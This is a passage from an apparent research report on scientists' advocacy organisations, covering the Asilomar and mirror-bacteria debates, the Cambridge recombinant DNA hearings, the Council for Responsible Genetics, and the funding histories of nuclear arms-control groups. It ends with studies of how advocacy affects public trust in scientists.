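The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose objections Fredrickson summarises, criticised the choice of participants, the control of dissent and the narrow scope of the discussion. The organisers had invited no environmental groups and few experts in infectious disease. Baltimore told the meeting at the start that it would not deal with biological warfare or the genetic engineering of people. Krimsky admitted that a more open process might have lost control of the issues.

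The omission of weapons looks worst in retrospect. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to use the new methods to make germs resistant to antibiotics, one of the things the 1974 letter had asked scientists not to do. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and their spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Participants treated the danger as one of accidents by well-meaning researchers, though discussing weapons would hardly have stopped the programme.

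Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, while the halt was in force, and Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976. The federal committee later reviewed safety plans that companies chose to submit, but it had no power over who owned or profited from the technology.

The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. The scientists barely agreed on a grade of laboratory in three and a half days, and they were not going to settle the ethics of altering human genes. The agenda's narrowness would have mattered less if the participants had set up a body to take up the postponed subjects. The federal committee took up gene therapy eight years later, at the suggestion of a presidential commission, and it never took charge of weapons.

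About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary (AI researchers had held their own meeting there in 2017). This time the programme included biological weapons, AI and synthetic cells. Lawyers, ethicists and security specialists took part alongside the biologists. Participants also discussed a new warning from scientists about their own field.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists called in the journal *Science* for an end to efforts to create mirror bacteria, and published a long technical report on the danger. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, which could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread unchecked in soil and water. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror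 life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

Others had seen the problem earlier. Smith's workshop slides, *Opening remarks* (2025), quote a 1992 letter to *Science* and a 2010 magazine article, which both say mirror life would have no natural enemies. No organisation backed the letter or the article. BBC Science Focus reports that the European Union, the United States and China all later funded work towards mirror life, some of it as recently as 2019.

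Unlike Berg's group, the 2024 authors worked through an organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* page records a 2024 grant for a series of scientist-led dialogues on the threat. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has also supported the Fund. The Fund asked the National Academies to hold the workshop at which Smith spoke. The workshop took place on 29 September 2025, the same day as the last meeting of NIH's biotechnology panel.

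By July 2026 the Fund was recruiting staff and could point to several signs of official interest. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity groups report their own news, says that the World Health Organization and the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers had published explainers on mirror life. Britain had promised to work on the risk, and one American and one Chinese arms control group had jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. The Fund also provides the secretariat for a group that is drafting policy recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* page names the group's four leaders, including a former head of the FDA, the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen.

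That is impressive access for such a young organisation, and the change in scientific opinion is real influence, since no group is now known to be trying to make mirror life. Stopping has required little sacrifice so far. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the technology ten to thirty years away, and few careers or companies depend on a complete mirror organism. Limits on the steps towards one are harder to settle. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* described a summit planned for Singapore in September 2026 as the best near-term chance to build agreement on prohibiting the mirror ribosome, the machinery that would let a cell make mirror proteins. Such proteins could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so a ban would stop work that some researchers value. Some discussions also start from a position other than prohibition.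 The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that an American meeting in 2025, which the Fund helped to pay for, discussed how rules could develop alongside the science rather than whether the work should ever happen.

The Fund is also less likely than Berg's group to see its fears settled by experiment. Martin and Rowe could test that group's fears by feeding altered bacteria to mice in a secure laboratory. Researchers can study how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, but a full test would require making a mirror organism, which the Fund wants to prevent.

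## Science for the People and the Council for Responsible Genetics

Some biologists thought from the start that researchers should not write the safety rules for their own work. Many of them belonged to Science for the People, a radical scientists' group, or worked alongside it. They helped bring about the country's first local law on recombinant DNA, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in 1983 several of them founded the Council for Responsible Genetics. By then most biologists had stopped worrying about the danger the Cambridge law addressed, and the council worked on weapons, privacy and crops instead. It ran out of money in 2017.

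### From the Vietnam War to genetics

Science for the People began in the late 1960s as Scientists for Social and Political Action. Its founders opposed the Vietnam War and scientists' work for the military, and Moore traces their ideas to Marxism and the student New Left. Unlike the pacifists of the Society for Social Responsibility in Science, they wanted to restructure society. The group campaigned against weapons research and against racism and sexism in science.

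Its Boston chapter took up genetics before anyone had made recombinant DNA. Kostia Bergman, a microbiologist and longstanding member, told the story in a 1985 issue of the magazine Science for the People. In 1972 members wrote a pamphlet for high school teachers about possible misuse of cloning and genetic screening. After Berg's letter of 1974 they asked the organisers of Asilomar, without success, to discuss who would use the new methods and who should control them. They also tried to organise the technicians, janitors and bottle-washers in MIT's biology department, who would be exposed to any accident but had no say in the rules. The professors who ran the laboratories quickly confronted the organisers, and a technician who was due to present a survey of safety practices at a national meeting was prevented from going.

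After Asilomar, the group had to decide whether to join the debate about safety. Its members cared most about the commercial, military and medical uses of genetics, but the public and the press were interested in escaped bacteria. Some members hoped that joining the safety debate would gain them time for the larger debate about how genetics was used. Taking part also brought the group publicity and a new respectability.

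### Harvard's laboratory

The critics' first big public argument was in Ann Arbor in early 1976, after Susan Wright, a University of Michigan faculty member, questioned the university's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that more than 600 people attended a two-day forum. The faculty committees then approved the research almost unanimously.

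Harvard was meanwhile planning a P3 laboratory, the second-highest level of containment. On 8 June the Boston Phoenix, a weekly newspaper, ran the story under the headline "BIOHAZARDS AT HARVARD". The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park (The Harvard Crimson, *Testing ‘God’s Law’*), called a public hearing, which took place on 23 June. Vellucci warned of Frankenstein's monster, but he also told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not know their abbreviations (MIT's film of the hearing, *Hypothetical Risk*).

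Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, testified that the last people he would trust with his health were safety officials who said there was absolutely no danger. Ruth Hubbard, a Harvard biologist, also spoke against the laboratory. Councillor Saundra Graham concluded that scientists must be greatly divided if politicians, "known to make crazy decisions", had to settle the matter (Cambridge Day, 2026).

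On 7 July the council voted five to four for a three-month halt to experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. It also voted to set up a review board. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), the Boston critics complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides, and that the halt did not cover the supposedly safer work already under way at Harvard and MIT. They argued that the federal ranking of experiments relied on judgement rather than measured risk, so if it was wrong, the greater danger might come from work with almost no physical containment. They wanted a national halt that included industry and the military.

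### What the residents decided

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board, and a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) explains his reasoning. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral members would split into camps, each trying to win over the neutrals. He also decided against a board of scientists, because the question had reached the city through "a dispute within the scientific community" and most experts had already taken sides. He therefore picked residents with no stake in the research, including a nun on a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor. Sheldon Krimsky, a university teacher, also served. Hayes chaired the board, which had eight voting members after the city's acting health commissioner gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

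They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 they unanimously told the council that research could go ahead in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The most important was that every P3 experiment should use weakened bacteria of at least the EK2 grade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who favoured the research, thought that was strict enough for P4 work. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, Hayes replied that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the precaution caused researchers little trouble.

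The council passed the rules by nine votes to none on 7 February, after voting down Vellucci's amendment to ban the research altogether. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The halt had lasted seven months. It had very little effect on Harvard, since its new laboratory would not be ready until May or June, but MIT already had P3 laboratories available.

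The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977) required all recombinant DNA work in the city to follow the federal guidelines, whoever paid for it. Laboratories had to train their staff, test altered bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to find out whether any had colonised workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the technicians and one from the community, and a new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. The city could close a laboratory that broke the rules and fine it $200 a day. The ordinance also banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment.

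The critics got part of what they wanted. Technicians had a place on the safety committees, two years after the attempt to organise them at MIT had failed, and residents had reviewed a decision that scientists had expected to make themselves. But the board had considered only public health, because that was all Sullivan had asked it to consider. In its report, the board said that scientists alone should not decide what risks the public runs, and that the wider ethical questions needed a debate beyond its remit. Park and Thacher, both members of the Boston genetics group, thought no citizens' board could have gone much further without a stronger movement to support it.

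It is uncertain how much Science for the People contributed to this. *A Controversy On Tape*, a historical study of the dispute, finds that the group was only loosely in touch with Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, who presented themselves as independent experts. Other biologists kept quiet about their doubts because they feared colleagues would think them left-wing "kooks". The study quotes Rae Goodell's verdict that the critics had "no institutional base". But Sullivan's letter gives the scientists' dispute as the reason for having a lay board, and without public dissenters there would have been no visible dispute. Wald and Meselson disagreed about the research but both praised the board's work, and their praise gave its findings a credibility that neither side's experts had.

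The ordinance also increased support for federal control, which the critics had not intended. Friction with the city made Harvard keener on it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Park and Thacher saw the same change in other universities and in drug companies, which began to support a national law because it might override local ones. Without a national law, eight other cities and two states made their own rules.

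### Rules that suited the industry

In 1980 the city council revived the review board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The city then set stricter rules for companies than it had for universities. Biogen opened a laboratory there in 1983, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits.

Phillip Sharp, a co-founder of Biogen who was in the audience in 1976, says that settled rules removed a good deal of uncertainty for the company. David Clem, a council member in 1976 who later made his career developing property for biotechnology firms, gives the same explanation in GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). Both men profited from the boom, and companies would have wanted to be near Harvard and MIT anyway. But the record contradicts the fear that local regulation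 would drive the research away. King told GBH News that he would have liked stronger rules, and that the rules adopted had not stopped his colleagues "from becoming millionaires and billionaires".

### From a coalition to a council

The argument then moved to Congress and NIH, where it required lobbyists and expert witnesses, and Science for the People was poorly equipped for that. In the summer of 1976 some of its members had met environmentalists, including people from Friends of the Earth, to draft a statement calling for a halt to the research. Francine Simring of Friends of the Earth collected signatures, and on 7 March 1977 the signatories announced a Coalition for Responsible Genetic Research, with more than 500 individual and group members. Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club helped fund the coalition, which kept a lobbyist in Washington.

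The Committee for Responsible Genetics started in 1983 and later became the Council for Responsible Genetics. GeneWatch (2015), the council's magazine, lists thirteen founding members. Among them, King and Hubbard had testified in Cambridge, Krimsky had sat on the review board, and Wright had begun the dispute in Ann Arbor. Terri Goldberg, the committee's executive director by 1985, had worked on *Science for the People*. The committee was less radical than Science for the People. It published a magazine, commented on draft regulations and briefed legislators, much as the Federation of American Scientists did.

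### Weapons, seeds and genetic discrimination

Asilomar's organisers had kept biological warfare off the agenda, and the new group made it an early priority. By 1985 the group had collected more than 2,000 signatures on a petition about military biology and was trying to stop the army from building a laboratory at Dugway, Utah, for testing airborne germs. It also briefed Congress that year on the use of gene splicing to make weapons.

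The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 made it a federal crime to develop or possess biological weapons. The council says it asked Francis Boyle, a law professor on its advisory board, to draft the legislation. If so, its link to the Act is unusually direct, because few advocacy groups can cite the text of a law as evidence of their influence. But the United States had been obliged to prohibit such weapons at home since 1975, when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so the council probably had more effect on the law's timing and wording than on whether Congress would ever pass one. The Act allowed research for protective purposes, which was how the army described its work at Dugway.

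In 1999 the council started a Safe Seed campaign, asking seed sellers to pledge not to knowingly sell genetically modified seed. Tufts University's *Council for Responsible Genetics*, an archive's history of the group, reports that a tenth of American seed catalogues carried the pledge by 2001. The pledge changed what buyers were told, but it may have been easy for sellers to sign, since companies developed most modified seed for large commercial farms rather than gardeners.

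The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops employers and health insurers from using people's genetic information against them, but does not cover life insurance. According to the Tufts history, the council helped to found and direct a coalition of more than 500 organisations that supported the bill, and compiled the first record of people who had suffered such discrimination. The record was the more distinctive contribution, because opponents could call genetic discrimination hypothetical until somebody produced cases. But the coalition had several founders, and its members included medical associations and patients' groups with far more influence in Congress. Legislators had also been introducing similar bills since the mid-1990s. The council can fairly claim to have helped put the problem on the agenda, but it was one of many groups that got the law passed.

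### Two closures and a revival

The council did all this with a tiny staff. SourceWatch's *Council for Responsible Genetics* lists three employees under an earlier president, Sujatha Byravan, and a $100,000 grant from the Ford Foundation in 2005. Ford's grants for 2005 to 2007 came to $420,000. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Council For Responsible Genetics Inc* show that the council's total income in 2012 was $223,989, so Ford had probably been a major funder.

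The council's income fell to about $157,000 in 2013 and $55,000 in 2016. ProPublica shows identical figures for 2014 and 2015, which looks like a duplicated filing. The 2016 accounts imply that the council began that year with about $7,000. In 2017 it received nothing, spent its last $34,898 and ended the year with no assets. The filings show that it had in practice stopped operating by the end of 2017, although the Tufts history still dates it from 1983 to the "present".

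Neither record contains a reason for the closure. Lack of money is the obvious explanation, and the council had also failed to find successors to its founders. In late 2015, 32 years after he helped start the organisation, Krimsky was chairing the board and acting as executive director. The last director listed in the filings, Andrew Kimbrell, took no salary and was already running the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group in Washington.

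Science for the People's first organisation had closed long before. In 1985 its editors wrote that their special issue on biotechnology had "stretched our resources to the limit", and they needed a grant to send copies to teachers and legislators. The magazine stopped in 1989. In 2014 a conference on the group's history at the University of Massachusetts Amherst brought former members together with younger scientists, and the conference website put the old issues online. A new organisation grew out of the meeting and relaunched the magazine in 2019. It had the old group's name, its archive and the help of some former members, but nobody had kept the group going in between.

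### After the hazard shrank

By 1985 Ross Feldberg, a biochemist writing in Science for the People, was calling laboratory safety "officially a 'dead' topic". Critics who objected to looser federal rules were always outnumbered. Bergman thought researchers had united to defend their work without any real new evidence that it was safe. He was wrong about the evidence, as the Falmouth meeting and the mouse experiments show, but right that the critics had lost their audience. The critics had used the safety debate to get a hearing for their other concerns, and once biologists stopped being afraid, they had less reason to listen to those concerns.

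The critics have a better record on commerce. Krimsky wrote in 1977 that academic science had "become an industry". In the 1985 issue Marc Lappé described how Genentech, Boyer's company, had decided against developing a malaria vaccine. A company vice president explained in a paper that the vaccine did not fit its strategy of favouring products that could reach the market early. Malaria threatened at least 200 million people, most of them poor, and public money had paid for much of the underlying science. A malaria vaccine turned out to be very hard to make, so Genentech might have failed anyway, but its reasoning was what the critics had predicted. Sharp answers that the same industry has produced cures nobody could have dreamed of in 1976, but this doesn't contradict the critics, whose complaint was about which diseases companies would choose.

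Their warnings about genetic information have also held up well. The 1972 pamphlet had covered genetic screening when it was still rare. By 2015 the testing company 23andMe had more than a million customers, and two contributors to GeneWatch warned that people were clicking "I agree" on contracts that companies could later change without telling them directly. The same issue also carried a more reassuring study, run jointly with testing companies, which found that most customers understood their results. When 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among the assets for sale.

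The council's doubts about eating modified crops have fared worse. A National Academies committee reviewed the research in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than others. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, told The Harvard Crimson that the original fears were both overblown and not strong enough, because nearly everyone had worried about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. His criticism is fair to make of the Cambridge hearings, but it applies much less to the people who later campaigned against biological weapons.

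## Funding, purpose, access and credibility compared

Ten organisations that grew out of alarm over nuclear weapons or recombinant DNA are documented well enough to compare. Six still exist, including one that closed and restarted. One of the four that closed for good, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, was a government body, but it did the work that an organisation of the Asilomar scientists might have done.

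| Organisation | Founded | Main source of money | Lowest point | What revived or ended it | Latest known budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | 1945 | Members' dues, later foundations and government | 1969–70: about $7,000 a year, two chapters left | Jeremy Stone became full-time president | $29.4 million (2024) |
| *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | 1945 | Foundations, later individual donors too | 2005: almost unable to pay staff | A new director's contacts among funders | $3.5 million (year to June 2025) |
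| Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists | 1946 | About 15,000 donors | 1948: advised to stop fundraising | Trustees disagreed on a programme and dissolved it in 1951 | Closed |
| Pugwash Conferences | 1957 | Cyrus Eaton, then foundations and host countries' academies | 1964: American group had $500 left | Ford Foundation grants | $45,000 in hand (American group, 1966) |
| Physicians for Social Responsibility | 1961 | Not known, probably members | Dormant until 1978 | New leaders took over the old name | $2.2 million (2021) |
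| Union of Concerned Scientists | 1969 | Foundations and members, now mostly individuals | No financial crisis on record | Not applicable | $54.5 million (fiscal 2025) |
| Science for the People | Late 1960s | Not known | 1989: magazine stopped | A 2014 conference led to a new organisation | Not known |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | 1975 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1996: NIH's director tried to abolish it | Gene therapy gave it new work; NIH replaced it in 2019 | Closed |
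| Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility | 1981–82 | Foundation grants | Around 1990: might not have paid its staff | A $275,000 gift for civil liberties work; dissolved in 2013 | Closed |
| Council for Responsible Genetics | 1983 | Foundations, probably Ford above all | 2016: income of $55,000 | Money ran out in 2017 | Closed |

### Ford, MacArthur and the lean years after 1991

Most of these low points came before the early 1970s or after the late 1980s, and few of them followed a failure. The federation, for example, had campaigned for a test ban treaty and nearly disappeared in the years after the country got one. From the early 1970s to the end of the Cold War, a few large foundations paid for work on nuclear weapons issues, and a group's finances depended heavily on what those foundations wanted to support.

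In March 1973 the Ford Foundation's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Evangelista traces the idea to Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had led the federation and attended the first Pugwash conference, and McGeorge Bundy, the foundation's president and Kennedy's former national security adviser. Both worried that the experts of the Second World War generation would soon be gone and that nobody was training replacements.

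Harvard received $3 million of Ford's money and Cornell $400,000 over five years, with other early grants going to MIT and an institute in Geneva. More than 400 research fellows passed through Harvard's new centre over the next 25 years. Ford recognised the problem of succession earlier than most of the scientists' own organisations, but it responded by funding universities, so the advocacy groups still had to find the money to hire the people trained there.

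Ford also tried to make its support permanent. In 1978 it gave Cornell's Peace Studies Program a $500,000 endowment, on condition that the university add $250,000 and also contribute $30,000 a year, rising over time. Evangelista, a longtime member of the programme, reports that Cornell never paid the annual sum. A vice president warned in 1983 that the university might be "delinquent" in its promises to Ford, and later appeals to administrators also failed. A foundation that has moved on to other subjects has little reason to enforce an old agreement, and its staff may have forgotten it.

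The MacArthur Foundation started its programme on peace and security in 1984 under Ruth Adams, who had edited the *Bulletin* for many years. In seven years she helped give $133 million to 655 recipients, an average of about $200,000 each. They ranged from Harvard to Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, and included anthropologists and sociologists as well as physicists. Spreading the money widely allowed unusual ideas to be heard, but hundreds of recipients now depended on one foundation's continued support.

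Foundations lost much of that interest when the Cold War ended. Ford turned to education and social justice in the United States. MacArthur kept making grants for international security but extended the programme to sustainability, migration and refugees. Jeremy Stone complained in these years of "disarray in the foundation world". Russia and the United States still had thousands of warheads each, but the foundations had become less worried about them.

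### MacArthur's departure

In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation replaced its many small grants with a "Big Bet" on nuclear weapons, worth about $100 million over six years. Its goals were a stronger and more stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* page credits the grantees with useful policy proposals and with keeping channels between governments open, but reports that the foundation could see no "line-of-sight" to either goal. After a review in late 2020, the foundation decided to leave the field. It made its last nuclear grants in 2022, as part of a closing programme of roughly $30 million, and the work ended in 2024.

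In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon objected that every year without a nuclear war had been a success for MacArthur, and he blamed the decision on fashion. Krepon owed much of his career to such grants, and a year without nuclear war doesn't prove that the grants prevented one. But the foundation had chosen a test that its grantees could fail no matter how well they worked, because only governments can negotiate a treaty, and relations between Washington and Moscow were worsening throughout the period.

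MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews with grantees, experts and other funders. MacArthur had been the largest foundation left in the field. It gave ten core organisations $12.8 million in flexible grants to help them adjust to losing its funding, and nearly half of them had found some replacement money by the end of the evaluation. Most were "anxious but hopeful" about the future, and a couple thought their own organisation or the whole field was in crisis.

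The evaluators also found that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Ford had paid to train a new generation fifty years earlier. Fellowships produce qualified people, but organisations need steady income to offer them long-term jobs.

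The size of the gap MacArthur left is uncertain. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), Toma expected it to be about $5 million a year after allowing for new funders. Figures from a grants database, quoted in the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, suggest a larger drop in annual funding, from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. These annual totals can mislead, because a large multi-year grant may count entirely in the year a foundation awards it.

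A group of funders has since filled part of the gap. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge would give out $10.2 million over two years. The two-year total matches the gap Toma expected each year, but it is less than a third of what MacArthur spent in an average year of its Big Bet. The consortium's members also make grants separately. When Carnegie Corporation announced awards of $300,000 to $800,000 to twenty organisations, only eight came from the consortium's call for proposals. According to Carnegie Corporation, one of the consortium's projects is a $600,000 MIT study of whether inspectors could verify the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in space.

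Ploughshares, a grantmaker that has raised money for nuclear work since 1981, funds several of the scientists' organisations. Its *Steadfast in a Fractured World* (2025) lists main grants of $105,000 to the Union of Concerned Scientists, $90,000 to the federation and $80,000 to the *Bulletin* in the year to June 2025. These grants are small relative to the recipients' total budgets, though $90,000 matters more to the federation's four-person nuclear team. Ploughshares' president, Emma Belcher, calls funding for the field "dangerously low relative to the risks". She has an interest in saying so, because Ploughshares depends on donations and was appealing for year-end gifts in November 2026. But she also knows the subject well, having previously directed MacArthur's nuclear programme.

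Belcher, Adams and Kennette Benedict each moved between a funder and an organisation that works on nuclear weapons. Such moves help foundations find good projects, and Benedict's contacts saved the *Bulletin*. But these moves also disadvantage applicants whom nobody at a foundation knows.

### What each source of money costs

A patron can act quickly, but the organisation also takes on the patron's reputation, as Pugwash did with Cyrus Eaton. Frank Long, the chemist who founded Cornell's programme, liked to say that "those who lie down with dogs wake up with fleas", and he would accept money from a fortune made by harming society only after the person who made it had died. His colleague Judith Reppy invoked this rule when somebody suggested seeking money from the foundations of Charles and David Koch, whose company worked in oil and mining, and the programme's steering committee agreed with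 her. Harvard and MIT took $3.7 million from the same source in 2017. Long's rule protects an organisation's reputation but can deprive it of funding. If Pugwash had applied it to Eaton, the scientists might not have met in 1957.

Having several foundations as funders instead of one patron protects an organisation less than it seems to, because foundations read the same news and often change priorities together, as they did after 1991. Foundations can also influence an organisation's conclusions before the research starts. Evangelista reports that in 2015 Reppy and Catherine Kelleher applied to MacArthur for money to continue a project on a world without nuclear weapons, which they had begun with a Carnegie grant. The foundation's staff told them to work on "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers" instead. In 2022 MacArthur was paying other researchers to question whether nuclear deterrence works,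 so a group that had changed its subject in 2015 to suit the foundation would again have been at odds with its priorities.

Government grants can be large, but an election can end them. In 2025 the Trump administration closed Minerva, a Defense Department programme that had funded university research on security since 2008. It also dismissed most of the staff of the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress had set up as an independent body. The federation's growing income from federal awards carries a similar risk.

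Officials may also want to use research in ways the researcher dislikes. The political scientist Jason Lyall, using Minerva funding, found that American airstrikes in Afghanistan and Iraq were associated with more insurgent attacks nearby. After one presentation, some listeners pointed out that the attacks were predictable enough to help the Air Force choose its next targets. They offered him better data if he would run the analysis in near-real time, but he refused.

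Individual donors rarely act together, and few could change an organisation's programme by threatening to leave. But they are an unreliable source of income because they give in response to alarm and a clear message. The Emergency Committee no longer had a clear message, though donors were still willing to give. The March of Dimes lost its donors after a vaccine eased their alarm.

Mixed funding helps only if the sources are likely to fail at different times. Around 1991 public alarm about nuclear weapons and foundation interest in them faded together, so a group that worked only on that issue could lose donations and grants at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists was less exposed because it was already raising money for work on global warming.

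### Broadening and the experts who remain

Taking on new subjects can keep an organisation solvent, but it may also push out the people who understand its original subject. A useful test is whether the organisation still has specialists on that subject whose work outsiders rely on.

The Union of Concerned Scientists passes easily because it has a large global security programme. The federation and the *Bulletin* also pass, but less securely than they appear to, because both rely on the federation's small nuclear team for the arsenal estimates published in the *Bulletin*'s Nuclear Notebook. If that team broke up, both would lose their best-known source of nuclear facts. The federation has already dropped government secrecy from its list of initiatives.

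Physicians for Social Responsibility still lists nuclear weapons among its three main subjects, and Pugwash never stopped working on disarmament. The nuclear work of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, however, depended on volunteers and ended when they moved on.

Some grants make it hard to tell whether an organisation has drifted from its founding purpose. MacArthur's closing programme included $3.1 million for work on the links between nuclear power, climate change and security. This work does concern nuclear risk, since expanding nuclear power could spread the means of making weapons, so an organisation that moved its arms control staff onto it would still look faithful to its purpose. The evaluators found that the older core groups still tended to work on arms control and disarmament, while small communities of newer groups concentrated on climate change and on diversity.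 They concluded that the field lacked a shared identity. The way to distinguish broadening from drift is to check which groups still work on nuclear power and climate change now that MacArthur has stopped paying for it.

The test makes sense only while the danger a group was founded to address lasts. By the early 1980s the evidence on laboratory accidents with recombinant DNA was reassuring, and a group that kept a large staff on the subject would have been wasting money. The Council for Responsible Genetics was right to move on to weapons, privacy and crops. If it made a mistake, it was relying on a few funders and on founders who never handed over to successors.

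### Advisers, go-betweens and critics

Frank von Hippel has dealt with governments as an outside critic, a private go-between and an official. *Citizen Scientist*, by von Hippel and Kurokawa, describes how he wrote a book on scientific insiders and outsiders with a younger physicist, Joel Primack, and then chose to be an outsider. In the 1970s he and two Princeton colleagues organised a group that attacked the Atomic Energy Commission's plan to fuel the world's reactors with plutonium. Their analysis helped the Carter administration justify its 1977 attempt to end the programme, and Congress agreed five years later. In 1993 he joined the White House staff, where he helped start programmes to protect nuclear material in Russia from theft. Working outside government left him free to criticise the plutonium plan, but he needed a president willing to listen. In the White House he could help create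 a programme, though only for as long as the administration wanted him there.

Official advisers could discuss secret information with decision-makers. In return, they accepted limits on what they could say in public, and they were the most exposed to a change of government. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee after some of its members publicly opposed his plans. Frank Long, who had served on it, lost the chance to direct the National Science Foundation when Nixon learned he was against missile defence.

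Private go-betweens could try out ideas that diplomats were not yet free to propose. In exchange, they kept quiet about their hosts, as Bernard Lown did about human rights in the Soviet Union. A change of government could destroy a go-between's usefulness or suddenly increase it. The Soviet scientists whom von Hippel and Stone met in 1983 had no obvious influence on policy until Gorbachev took power and they turned out to be his advisers.

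Governments' attitudes to go-betweens also depended on who the go-betweens were. As Kennedy's adviser, Bundy opposed informal talks with Soviet scientists when Leo Szilard, a notorious maverick, proposed them, but he later funded such talks as president of the Ford Foundation, when better-connected scientists ran them. Backing well-connected scientists suited the foundation and probably reassured officials, but it left the people most likely to question official thinking least likely to get funding.

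Critics outside government could publish anything they had evidence for, and they lost the least when an administration changed. The Union of Concerned Scientists has kept using Congress, the courts and the states while federal agencies were closed to it. Critics' main difficulty is that the best evidence is often secret. The union's case on reactor cooling became much stronger after a public hearing revealed that the government's own researchers had doubts. Critics can also get many meetings but have little effect. In 2025 the Physicists Coalition took 27 people to 52 congressional offices to argue for arms control, according to Ploughshares, but New START still expired the following February.

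Hardly any of these descriptions fit the biologists. NIH paid for their research, and its officials were scientists who had the same training and read the same journals. These ties gave the biologists access that lasted through several changes of president. The public had no comparable access until Cambridge held its own hearings.

### Advocacy and public trust

Scientists have long feared that they would lose the public's trust if they campaigned. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in an experiment designed in 2014 and published in 2017. According to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of the team, more than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. The researchers varied the post across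 six levels of advocacy, from reporting a finding to supporting a particular policy. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that five of the six statements did not harm the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues. Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

That exception suggests that people cared more about which policy Wilson supported than about whether he supported one. But they were judging a man they had never heard of after reading one post, whereas an organisation asks the same people for attention and money for years while its opponents dispute what it says. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but warned that it was no "green light" for scientists to say anything they liked.

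*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effect of a real and much more partisan act, the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans online and showed half a summary of the endorsement and the other half a text about the journal's new visual design. He compared the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump.

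Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 of a standard deviation, a large effect, and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. When Zhang offered all participants articles about vaccines and new variants of the virus, 37 percent of the Trump supporters who had not seen the endorsement asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with 23 percent of those who had. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, but by only 0.13 to 0.16 of a standard deviation. The endorsement raised Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* only slightly, and there was little sign that it changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

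Zhang attributes the difference from Kotcher's result to the strength of the advocacy. On Donner's scale, asking people to vote a certain way is stronger advocacy than recommending a policy. The scientists' organisations have mostly recommended policies, so they should be nearer to Dr Wilson on that scale than to *Nature*. But the Union of Concerned Scientists has spent years in public conflict with two Republican presidents. Conservatives may see little difference between that and an endorsement, and Zhang leaves open whether criticism alone would have done the same damage.

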